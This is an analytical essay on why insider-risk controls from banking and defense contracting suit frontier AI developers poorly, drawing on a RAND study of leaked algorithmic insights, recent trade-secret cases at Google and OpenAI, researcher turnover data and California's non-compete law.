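# Why insider controls from banking and the defense industry fit frontier AI developers poorly

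## How banks and defense contractors control insiders, and what those controls assume

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's premises, systems or knowledge, who may do harm deliberately or by mistake. Bank tellers, engineers at missile manufacturers and researchers at AI companies are all insiders. Locks and firewalls do little against them, because their jobs give them access past both. Organizations therefore run insider-risk programs, which use people, rules and monitoring to prevent, detect and handle harm by insiders. Banks built their programs mainly against theft and fraud, while defense contractors, the private companies that do military work for a government, built theirs mainly against espionage and leaks.

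Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. A rival or a foreign government might want an insider to hand over a developer's model weights or algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers store them as large files, and anyone who steals the files and has enough computing power can run the model. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether someone wrote it down or only remembers it.

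Frontier AI developers are young companies, while banks and defense contractors have decades of practice at controlling insiders, so the obvious advice is to borrow their controls. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a recent example, recommends that frontier developers adapt the technology control plan, a set of written procedures that defense contractors, chip makers and aerospace firms use to decide who may access export-controlled technology. Whether such borrowing works depends on what the older controls assume.

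### Controls in banks

The basic banking control is separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publishes a manual for its bank examiners. Under the manual's chapter *Internal Routine and Controls*, a loan officer should do no more than one of the following: make a loan, pay out the money, or accept the repayments.

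The FDIC calls for two-person control of reserve cash, securities and blank official checks, meaning that a second authorized person must approve or be present for any sensitive action. Two employees each hold one key or half of a combination, so neither can open the vault alone and a thief needs an accomplice. The arrangement can weaken without anyone intending it. An archived FDIC manual page gives the example of a bank that kept bearer bonds in a drawer with two locks but left both keys within easy reach of its tellers.

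Mandatory leave helps banks detect embezzlement. The FDIC recommends that all officers and employees stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. An embezzler usually has to be present to alter records and answer questions, so a two-week absence gives discrepancies time to surface. This works only if someone else does the absent person's job. The FDIC also suggests suspending or restricting the person's computer access during the leave. It calls such leave policies highly effective against embezzlement but offers no figures.

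Federal law also limits whom a bank may hire. Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars anyone convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working at an insured bank unless the FDIC consents in writing. Entering a pretrial diversion program for such an offense counts as well. The FDIC publishes the names of people it knows are banned. Congress loosened the ban in December 2022, and the FDIC updated its rules to match, effective October 2024. The FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024) explains that many offenses now stop counting after seven years, or five years after release from prison, and minor ones such as shoplifting or fare evasion after one year. Certain listed federal crimes still carry a ban of at least ten years. A bank must make a "reasonable, documented inquiry" into each applicant's history but may choose how to do so.

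In the securities business, a record follows people from firm to firm. Brokers and investment advisers' representatives must register, and when one of them leaves for any reason, the firm has 30 days to file a Form U5 with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. According to FINRA's *Form U5*, the firm must state why the person left and amend the form if reportable matters come to light later. The regulators keep jurisdiction over the person for at least two more years.

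FINRA requires firms to give complete and accurate information on Form U5, which they file when a registered employee leaves. In *Obligation to Provide Timely, Complete and Accurate Information on Form U5*, FINRA warned firms that citing a breach of "firm policy" is not enough and that they must identify the policy and describe the conduct. Other firms use the information when they hire, and investors can see some of it in BrokerCheck, a public database. But the form covers only registered securities staff, so firms don't file one for a teller or loan officer without that registration.

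Suppose a company's finance clerk phones the bank and asks it to wire $4 million to a supplier. The FFIEC's *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, older guidance from the council through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, describes the bank's procedure. The bank records the call, tests the caller with a code word or calls the company back, and checks whether the company has authorized this clerk to order payments. Together, these steps catch an outsider who impersonates the customer and make it hard for a bank employee to invent an instruction.

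An operator in the wire room then keys in the order. A second employee, at a second terminal, checks it for accuracy and authorization before the bank releases it to the Federal Reserve. This check catches an operator who has swapped in a friend's account number. It may be the bank's last chance to do so, because payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, settle immediately and irrevocably, according to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025). A single payment can reach just under $1 billion.

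An operator might try to bypass the second employee by creating a fictitious one, so FDIC examiners check that the administrators who set up user accounts cannot send payments themselves, and that nobody who sends wires has more than one set of credentials. A bank can also set its software to reject an order that exceeds the operator's dollar limit, arrives outside permitted hours or goes to a barred country. Afterwards, the bank reconciles its payments against records from a different system. Each message carries a sequence number, so a missing message leaves a gap in the numbering.

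An operator can get past these controls if the checker is complicit or approves orders without reading them. The two-week absence may still expose the culprits if they have to keep adjusting records to hide the loss.

### Controls at defense contractors

US contractors that handle classified information work under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*. The 2020 version made the manual a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117.

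The controls start with vetting, which means checking a person's background, contacts and finances before and during access. A security clearance is the government's form of vetting, but a clearance alone does not grant access. *Acronyms and Definitions*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines an authorized person as someone who has a favorable decision on eligibility, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need-to-know. Need-to-know limits a person to the information that their present task requires, and an authorized holder of that information decides whether a colleague meets the test.

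For especially sensitive work, the government adds compartments, each a defined body of information open only to listed people. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance can therefore work down the hall from a program for years and know nothing about it. The contractor rule recognizes two kinds of compartment, special access programs and sensitive compartmented information. The second concerns intelligence sources and methods.

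Vetting continues after someone receives a clearance. Between scheduled reinvestigations, the government runs automated checks of records on cleared people, which the rule calls continuous evaluation and many people call continuous vetting. Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, contractors and their cleared employees must also report signs of an insider threat and events that may affect someone's eligibility. Intelligence agencies also require prepublication review, in which the agency checks texts by current and former staff before they may publish them.

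Since November 2016, cleared contractors have also had to run an insider-threat program. The National Law Review attributes this requirement in large part to concern about large-scale thefts of classified data such as Edward Snowden's. Snowden worked for a contractor and held a clearance, so he had already passed the earlier controls. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Procedures*, a contractor appoints a senior official to run the program, which gathers, combines and reports information that indicates a potential or actual insider threat. Security, cybersecurity and human resources offices each hold part of the relevant records. Government officials review the contractor's security, sometimes without notice. The contractor also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing to the government that it has done so.

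Under the eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, an engineer at a defense contractor who drafts a Top Secret report on a new sensor must date the draft on the day it is created and mark every page with its classification. The contractor must formally record the report when the engineer finishes it, when the company has kept it for more than 180 days, or when it goes off site. The report gets a serial number and each copy gets a copy number, unless the supervising agency agrees to a looser rule, as it may for files on an approved computer system.

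At a defense contractor, an employee who takes a numbered copy of a Top Secret report signs a receipt. At the end of each working day, someone checks that all classified material has been locked away. Guards may search people as they leave, and the company can choose to search only a random sample. The contractor needs written authorization from the government customer to send the report to another site, and an employee who carries it there by hand inventories it before leaving and again on return. The contractor counts all its Top Secret material once a year. When nobody needs the report any longer, two authorized people destroy it, and the contractor keeps the record of destruction for two years.

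The exit search may catch the engineer who walks out with paper. The receipts and the annual count show that copy 2 is missing and who last signed for it, and the rule on destruction makes it hard for an employee to log a document as shredded and take it home. But counting documents does not reveal that somebody photographed a page and put it back, and it cannot track what the engineer remembers. To protect what employees remember, the contractor bans them from discussing classified matters over unsecured telephones or in public places, but beyond that it has to rely on vetting and on colleagues who report what they see.

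### Five assumptions behind the controls

Insider controls assume certain conditions that bank wire rooms and weapons programs meet so routinely that few people there need to think about them. Five of these conditions matter for AI developers.

| What the controls assume | Controls that depend on it | Feature of AI developers that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can locate and count the protected thing | Reconciliation, sequence numbers, numbered copies, annual inventory | Researchers carry valuable algorithmic insights in their heads |
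| Managers can divide duties in advance | Separation of duties, two-person control, need-to-know | Small research teams need broad access to code, experiments and models |
| The employer or the state keeps a hold on people who leave | Form U5, the Section 19 bar, nondisclosure agreements | Researchers change jobs often, and California bans non-compete agreements (contracts that bar an employee from joining a rival for a time after leaving) |
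| Disclosure is not part of the job | Exit searches, permission to send documents off site, prepublication review | Researchers publish papers and speak in public |
| The state supplies vetting and legal backing | Clearances, continuous evaluation, FBI record checks, the Section 19 bar | Private employers vet an international workforce under ordinary employment law |

Counting detects theft best when the asset is money. If an embezzler takes $50,000, some account is $50,000 short, and a careful reconciler should find the gap. Counting classified papers reveals a theft only if the thief takes the paper itself rather than a copy. An AI developer can know which machines hold its model weights and can log who reads them, but a thief would copy the files and leave the originals in place, so a yearly inventory would find nothing missing.

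Algorithmic insights are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that they generally do not exist as a single digital artifact. Defense security covers knowledge as well as documents, since the contractor rule in the eCFR defines information to include "any knowledge that can be communicated", whatever its form. But the defense system has no way to count such knowledge, so for remembered secrets it relies on choosing people carefully and limiting what each of them learns. An AI developer that wants to protect its insights has to borrow these two controls, which interfere with how people work more than the rest of the system does.

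Duties are easy to divide in a wire room because everybody knows the steps beforehand, but small banks still struggle to do it. The FFIEC concedes that complete separation may be difficult for less complex institutions and suggests that they rotate duties and set up internal reviews of the payment orders that need an officer's review. The NCUA, which regulates US credit unions, goes further: under its *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), a credit union with few staff may have a board member approve its wires. A small staff therefore doesn't rule out the control by itself. A board member can fill in because approving a wire takes little expertise, but judging whether a colleague's change to a training run is honest takes someone who understands the run. On a small team, the only such person may be the colleague's closest collaborator.

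Need-to-know has a related difficulty. Under the contractor rule, a person has a need to know if they require the information to fulfill a classified contract or program, so whoever decides on access can check the request against that contract or program. But a researcher looking for a better training method often cannot say in advance which of the company's earlier experiments will matter.

Banks have limited control over employees who leave. Form U5 warns the next employer about misconduct, but it doesn't stop an honest trader from taking know-how to a competitor. Section 19 applies only after a conviction or a diversion program. Controls in the defense industry are stronger because the government oversees both the old employer and the new one. An engineer who changes companies still needs a government eligibility decision to do classified work, and the eCFR requires contractors to cooperate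 with official investigations of former as well as current employees. AI researchers need no license or registration. A developer that dismisses one for mishandling secrets has no equivalent of Form U5 to file, so the next employer gets no such warning. The departure that harms a developer most may well be a lawful one, in which a researcher with a clean record joins a rival.

A payments clerk gives up nothing by keeping quiet about customers' transfers. A defense engineer may give up more, but knows which facts to protect, because an official with legal authority to classify information approves a classification guide that lists those facts and how long they must be protected. AI researchers built their field largely through papers and conference talks, and many still want to publish. No official issues a classification guide for a private company's unclassified research, so the developer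 has to decide what to keep secret and then persuade its own staff to respect that decision.

Banks rely on the state to help screen their staff, though this is easy to overlook because their controls look like ordinary office procedure. The FBI will check the fingerprints of a bank's job applicants, and Congress has restricted whom banks may hire. In defense, the state does nearly everything an employer could not do itself, including investigating applicants and deciding who is eligible. An AI developer that vets its own staff has no such powers, and California law complicates the use of outside background investigators.

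The government could change this last assumption soonest. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. Just Security reports that the memorandum named help with personnel vetting as one form the assistance may take. Its article treats this as a pledge that the administration has yet to carry out in full. The help is also limited to companies that choose to take part, whereas a defense contractor that refuses government vetting loses its access to classified work.

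## Secrets carried as ideas rather than files

Suppose a research team at an AI company discovers that changing the order of a model's training data cuts the computing power needed for training by a fifth. The finding is soon recorded in the team's code, a memo and slides, and a dozen people remember it. An employee could pass it to a rival by sending the memo or by describing the method over dinner. Software that monitors files has a fair chance of catching the memo but will miss the conversation.

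An AI developer has more to lose from employees talking than a bank or defense contractor does, because some of its most valuable secrets are short enough to say aloud. Loan officers and radar engineers can also leak information in conversation, but a banker can't steal money that way, and a full set of radar drawings is too much for anyone to recite.

### How RAND studied leaks of ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out to list the ways an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight and to match defenses to them, building on an earlier RAND report about model weights. Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop the researchers held in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

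The experts judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers. The attackers ranged from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state agency that can spend $1 billion over several years. The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. They scored the defenses in the same way, then compared the two sets of scores to see where a proposed defense was too weak or stricter than necessary.

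The resulting list has 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them carried over from the report on weights. Most of the six additions need no access to a file. They include listening to a building from outside, recording conversations inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, or drawing sensitive information from someone through seemingly innocent conversation. The list also includes former employees, because of what they remember.

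The experts worried most about human intelligence, the collection of secrets from people rather than machines. Its methods include bribery, blackmail, seduction and placing a trained agent in a job at the target company. An employee can also reveal secrets by accident, in a casual chat or a conference talk, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such leaks among the major risks that technical controls alone cannot address.

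Elicitation works because the target doesn't notice it. A stranger at a conference dinner might offer a wrong explanation of why some training method fails and wait for a researcher to correct it. According to RAND, AI researchers are easy targets because they enjoy open technical discussion, relax at receptions and dinners, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A researcher who explains why an experiment failed may think of it as shop talk, but one theme of the RAND discussions was that knowing what does not work is valuable.

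These findings are security specialists' judgments and don't measure how often each kind of leak happens. Three of the 20 experts listed human-intelligence attacks among their specialties, and only one listed AI research. The study is therefore better evidence of how spies operate than of what researchers tell each other.

### Which insights are easiest to lose

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect. One is its size and complexity. A person can memorize a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines. Another is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small team can keep some techniques to itself, but others are useless until the engineers who run the company's computers have them too.

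The medium also matters, because an insight may exist in code, in slides for the company's leadership or only in somebody's head, and a thief would need a different method for each. The training trick in the opening example exists in all three, so the company has to guard against every method. The last property is observability, or how much outsiders can work out from the finished product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that it works through a problem at length before it answers, but a subtle change to the training process may leave no visible sign. Insider controls are most useful for insights that outsiders can't see, since rivals will soon copy the visible ones.

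Transferability and shelf life also affect how much an attacker would want the insight. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, which can take anywhere from weeks to years.

A secret's shelf life can be estimated roughly from the pace of algorithmic progress. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as algorithms improved. At that rate, a secret that halves the computing power needed is worth about eight months of ordinary progress, and the invented trick that saves a fifth is worth about two and a half.

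A bank can keep its most valuable assets in its most secure vault, but AI developers can't count on their most valuable ideas being easy to protect. RAND researchers found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which is one of the most important ideas in the field and also compact. Workshop participants said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

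A thief who wants the whole training system, by contrast, still has to take files, so controls on files protect a developer's engineering better than they protect its discoveries.

### Weights, a page and a sentence

Consider a hypothetical developer that limits how fast data can leave its network to 1 megabyte per second. Its best model has a trillion weights, and each takes up one byte, so the whole file is 1 terabyte. A thief who sends it out through the limit needs

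10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A one-page, plain-text explanation of the model's most important training technique is about 3,000 bytes and takes 3 milliseconds to send. If an employee tells a friend the key sentence in a bar, no data crosses the network and the company has no record of it.

The developer also uses two kinds of monitoring software. Data loss prevention software detects or blocks sensitive files leaving the company's systems, usually by looking for labels or known text. Behavior analytics software learns each user's normal activity and flags departures from it.

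| What leaves | Outbound limit | Data loss prevention | Behavior analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1 TB) | Gives security staff up to 11.6 days to notice and stop the transfer | Can recognize and block the file | Should flag such a long, large transfer |
| One page (3,000 bytes) | No useful delay | May catch a labeled or copied page, but can miss a paraphrase | Flags it only if the person does not normally handle such pages |
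| One spoken sentence | No effect | No effect | Nothing to flag, unless the person did some unusual reading beforehand |

A tighter limit would not protect the page. If the developer cut the rate a thousandfold, to 1 kilobyte per second, the weights would take almost 32 years to leave, but the page would still take only three seconds. Even a much looser limit than that would stop the company from doing business over the network. The limit also covers only the network, so the developer needs other controls to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

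If the company instead made its software strict enough to block every description of a training method, the software would also block much of its researchers' work, because they send each other technical text all day. Behavior analytics has a similar problem. It works well on a payments clerk, who does roughly the same thing every day, but a researcher may have good reason to open a dozen unfamiliar documents in an afternoon.

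Internal AI tools can weaken the controls on written material too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase might suggest a secret algorithm to an employee who has no permission to open the file containing it. The employee could then learn the algorithm without anyone copying the file.

Software can't stop an employee from revealing a secret in conversation, so the RAND report puts most weight on limiting how many people know it, through compartments that become stricter as the expected attacker becomes stronger. The report acknowledges that a developer can lock weights away on a few servers, but protecting ideas means restricting how people talk, travel and work together. The experts broadly agreed on compartments but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity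 doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against foreign states.

### Linwei Ding and the copied documents

The best-known conviction for stealing AI secrets involved files. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), court records show that he removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded the pages to a personal cloud account. They described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The case shows how an insider can get documents out, although much of the material concerned machines rather than training methods.

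Google was not alerted to Ding's uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after they began, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. When an internal investigator confronted him, Ding allegedly said that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google learned only after he resigned that he had been pitching his own company to investors in China. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if he was there, which shows that behavior analytics depends on accurate records.

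An outbound limit would not have slowed him down. At 3,000 bytes a page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which would take six seconds to upload at the hypothetical developer's rate. If diagrams made the files a hundred times larger, the upload would still have finished within ten minutes. But the copying left a record, so investigators could later count the files, date the uploads and present them to a jury.

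In January 2026 that jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the trade-secret convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would, when he took the files.

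On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The law allows up to ten years for each count of trade-secret theft, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge went above that range because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

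Ding was selling his experience as well as documents. In November 2023 he circulated a text for his start-up that advertised "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform", according to the indictment as quoted by Mint. He would have had that experience even if he had copied no files, so file controls could not have kept it at Google.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room

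The criminal case against Abdulrahman Alfozan concerns spoken information. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, planted a recording device in an executive conference room at one of the company's San Francisco offices. OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference*, reports that the room regularly hosts discussions of proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. According to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI fired him and referred the matter to the FBI, and the Justice Department had him arrested on October 9.

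Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At a hearing the following week, on November 24, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and had found company trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Judge Alex Tse still ordered his release on a $1 million bond.

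Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. In October, an attorney for Alfozan denied any foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). After the November hearing, his lawyer, David Rizk, said that most, if not all, of the government's concerns would prove unfounded.

KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that in early December, prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia. His attorney replied that he was complying fully with his release conditions and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). As of the November hearing, his trial was set for January 20, 2027, but his lawyers planned to ask for a later date.

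OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. These are all stored as files, so a company can check its logs for signs of access, but it has no comparable log of what people say in meetings. If the allegations are true, the recorder captured discussions before anyone wrote them into a document that data loss prevention software could label or block.

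Behavior analytics might have had relevant activity to detect. Kanchwala reports an allegation that Alfozan had earlier used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders. But many employees look up rooms and calendars for innocent reasons, and a system that flagged all of them would produce more false alarms than its operators could handle. According to OpenAI, its security team found the device before identifying the suspect.

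### Why the known cases mostly involve files

Ding's uploads left records, and prosecutors in Alfozan's case say they have a device and hundreds of recordings. A researcher who reveals a technique over dinner leaves no such evidence and may not realize they have revealed it. The employer may notice only that a rival has started using a similar method, which the rival could have discovered independently.

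Prosecutors would struggle to build a trade-secret case on an idea passed on in conversation. They have to show which secret someone took, and a copied document provides much of that proof. Public cases would therefore mostly involve copied files, even if most leaks happened through conversation. A developer that based its defenses on those cases would spend too much on protecting files and too little on preventing leaks through conversation.

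Planted recorders can also go unnoticed for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the Soviet Union planted a listening device in the US embassy in Moscow in 1945 and US intelligence did not discover it until 1952. The embassy was an obvious target for spies, so its staff had far more reason to expect a bug than a software company's staff would.

This evidence doesn't prove that AI companies lose more secrets through conversation than through copying files. Nobody has counted leaked conversations, and the opinions of 20 experts are a weak substitute for a count. Given this evidence, though, the small number of known cases is not reassuring.

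### Whether a stolen idea is any use

Stolen weights are useful almost at once, but the recipient of a stolen training method needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to turn it into a working model, and may need months to do so. If other developers discover the method in the meantime, the recipient gains very little from the theft.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on who receives it. Most criminals and many governments couldn't use one directly, but a rival AI developer or a well-funded state program could, because it already has the computers and the engineers. A thief who can't use an insight can sell it to someone who can.

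An idea may be worth more than a model to a recipient who can train their own. Stolen weights give them one system, which newer ones soon surpass, while a good method can improve every model they train afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole it before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later language model of their own much more useful.

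The Chinese company DeepSeek's experience suggests that good ideas can make up for some missing hardware, but that a company still needs a great deal of it to compete at the frontier. DeepSeek's models rivaled leading American ones on several benchmarks, and RAND researchers credit part of its success to algorithmic innovations. The company reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

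The objection is weakest for techniques applied after the expensive part of training. Many of these are cheap, and a small team needs little more than the idea itself to improve a model that somebody else has trained and released to the public.

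## Frequent job changes and California's ban on non-compete agreements

Many researchers who leave an AI developer go straight to a rival that can use what they know, and this is usually legal.

### How often researchers move, and where they go

Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's finding that 60% of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three direct rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI).

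Zeki also compared hires with departures. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio at 3 to 1 for Meta, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 22 to 1 for Anthropic. A company that slows its hiring gets a lower ratio even if its staff are no more likely to quit. Zeki may also have missed people who leave little trace in public sources.

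Retention rates measure departures more directly. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 80% of employees at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI were still at the company at the end of their second year. People write their own profiles and don't always update them. The figures cover employees in general rather than researchers alone, and predate the departures of 2026, when DeepMind lost John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, to OpenAI.

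None of this proves that AI developers lose staff unusually fast. SignalFire's retention figure for Meta as a whole was 64%, lower than for any of the three AI developers, and neither SignalFire nor Zeki gives comparable figures for banks or defense contractors. Departing AI staff differ from departing bank tellers in what they know. A bank that loses a fifth of its new tellers within two years has to recruit replacements, but the money in its vault is unaffected.

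### The chance that someone who knows a secret will leave

Suppose that *n* people know a secret, that a fraction *r* of employees stay for two years, and that people leave at a steady rate and independently of one another. The chance that any one of them stays for a year is then √*r*. The chance that at least one of them leaves within a year is

1 − *r*^(*n*/2).

With 20 people and a two-year retention rate of 80%, that comes to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With five people, it is about 43%. The table shows the same calculation for the other two developers and for the dozen people who remembered the training trick in the earlier example.

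| Two-year retention | 5 people know | 12 people know | 20 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Anthropic) | 43% | 74% | 89% |
| 78% (DeepMind) | 46% | 77% | 92% |
| 67% (OpenAI) | 63% | 91% | 98% |

Colleagues often leave together, so departures are not independent. Soon after Jumper went to Anthropic, two researchers who had worked with him on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, followed him. When people leave in groups, the chance that at least one goes in a given year is lower than in the table, but the team loses more of its knowledge each time. Nolan reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind.

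SignalFire's rates also describe people in their first two years at a company. People who know an important secret may have been there much longer. They may be more loyal than a typical new hire, or they may get more offers from rivals.

Most importantly, not everyone who leaves discloses the secret. Many keep their promises, and some move to jobs where it is of no use. If only one leaver in ten passed it on, the chance of losing it this way within a year would fall from 89% to about 19% for a group of 20, and from 43% to about 5% for a group of five. The one-in-ten rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. But smaller groups lower the risk whatever the true rate is, which is the main argument for restricting secrets to small compartments in a company whose staff are free to leave.

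### What turnover does to vetting, monitoring and exits

A developer that grows quickly also has to trust many newcomers. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year. A company that started the year with 1,000 researchers, grew at that rate and hired 22 people for every one who left would hire about 1,590 people and lose about 70. By the end of the year, at least 60% of its researchers would have worked there for less than 12 months. The growth rate and hiring ratio both come from Zeki but may not cover the same period, so the example is only a rough guide to Anthropic.

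Such a company has to vet more people in a year than it employed at the start of that year. Its managers have known most of their staff for only a few months, so it is harder for them to notice when someone changes. Behavior analytics has a similar weakness, because someone who joined in the spring and changed projects in the summer has hardly any record of normal activity for the software to compare against.

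Exit procedures matter more as more employees leave. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, and its *Complaint* (2025) describes in detail an exit procedure that failed. The account below is xAI's version of events, not the findings of a trial.

Li helped to train xAI's Grok models and had access to components across all of the company's technology. He had signed a confidentiality agreement on the day he started. On July 25, 2025, he allegedly renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted his system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for company documents and returned them all. xAI found the copying on August 11, during a routine review of its security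 logs.

The certificate was useless as a check because it relied on the departing employee's word. To catch the copying xAI describes, a company would have to review an employee's activity from the weeks before they resigned, and xAI had only four days to do that before the employee's last day. Mandatory leave would not help, because a researcher who has copied files, unlike an embezzler, doesn't need to keep coming to work to hide what they did.

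Sometimes departing employees simply keep receiving company information or retain access to it. In its answer to a second xAI lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) claimed that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and sometimes kept sending company information to those devices after the employees had left. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), Apple says a rare bug left an engineer who had joined OpenAI with access to confidential information on Apple's servers for weeks after his employment ended.

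Better procedures would fix most of these problems, but they would not erase what former employees remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these employees may not recognize what they know as proprietary. A researcher who would never take source code may still mention, in the first week of a new job, that a certain method stops working in very large models, to save colleagues time.

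### What California forbids employers to do

Employers in much of the United States could respond to frequent job changes with non-compete agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have headquarters or major offices in California, where employers can rarely use them. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a rule that dates to 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Its main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so they rarely help an employer whose researcher resigns.

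In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected the view, long held by some federal courts, that the rule allowed narrow restraints. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had signed an agreement not to serve certain of the firm's clients for 18 months after leaving. He could have worked as an accountant for anyone else, but the court held that the restriction was void because section 16600 has no exception for limited or reasonable restraints.

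California's legislature strengthened the ban with effect from January 2024. It wrote the *Edwards* rule into section 16600 and added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful to include a non-compete in an employment contract. Employers had to notify current staff, and many former staff, in writing that any such clauses they had signed were void. The notices matter because a void clause can still frighten people who don't know the law. Section 16600.5 makes void non-competes unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed them, and lets workers sue employers that try to enforce them. How far California can override a contract governed by another state's or country's law remains unsettled.

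An employer without a non-compete might still argue that a former employee cannot do the new job without drawing on the old employer's secrets, an argument lawyers call inevitable disclosure. It succeeded in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal case under Illinois law, in which the court kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at the maker of Gatorade for several months. A California appeals court rejected the argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte had moved from one lock maker to a direct competitor, and his old employer wanted to protect its pricing and marketing plans. The court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would give an employer the benefit of a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to.

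Under *Whyte*, an AI developer in California cannot keep a former researcher from joining a rival's training team solely because the researcher knows which training methods work. This would otherwise be the developer's most tempting argument, since a researcher who has spent two years learning those methods can hardly forget them in the new job.

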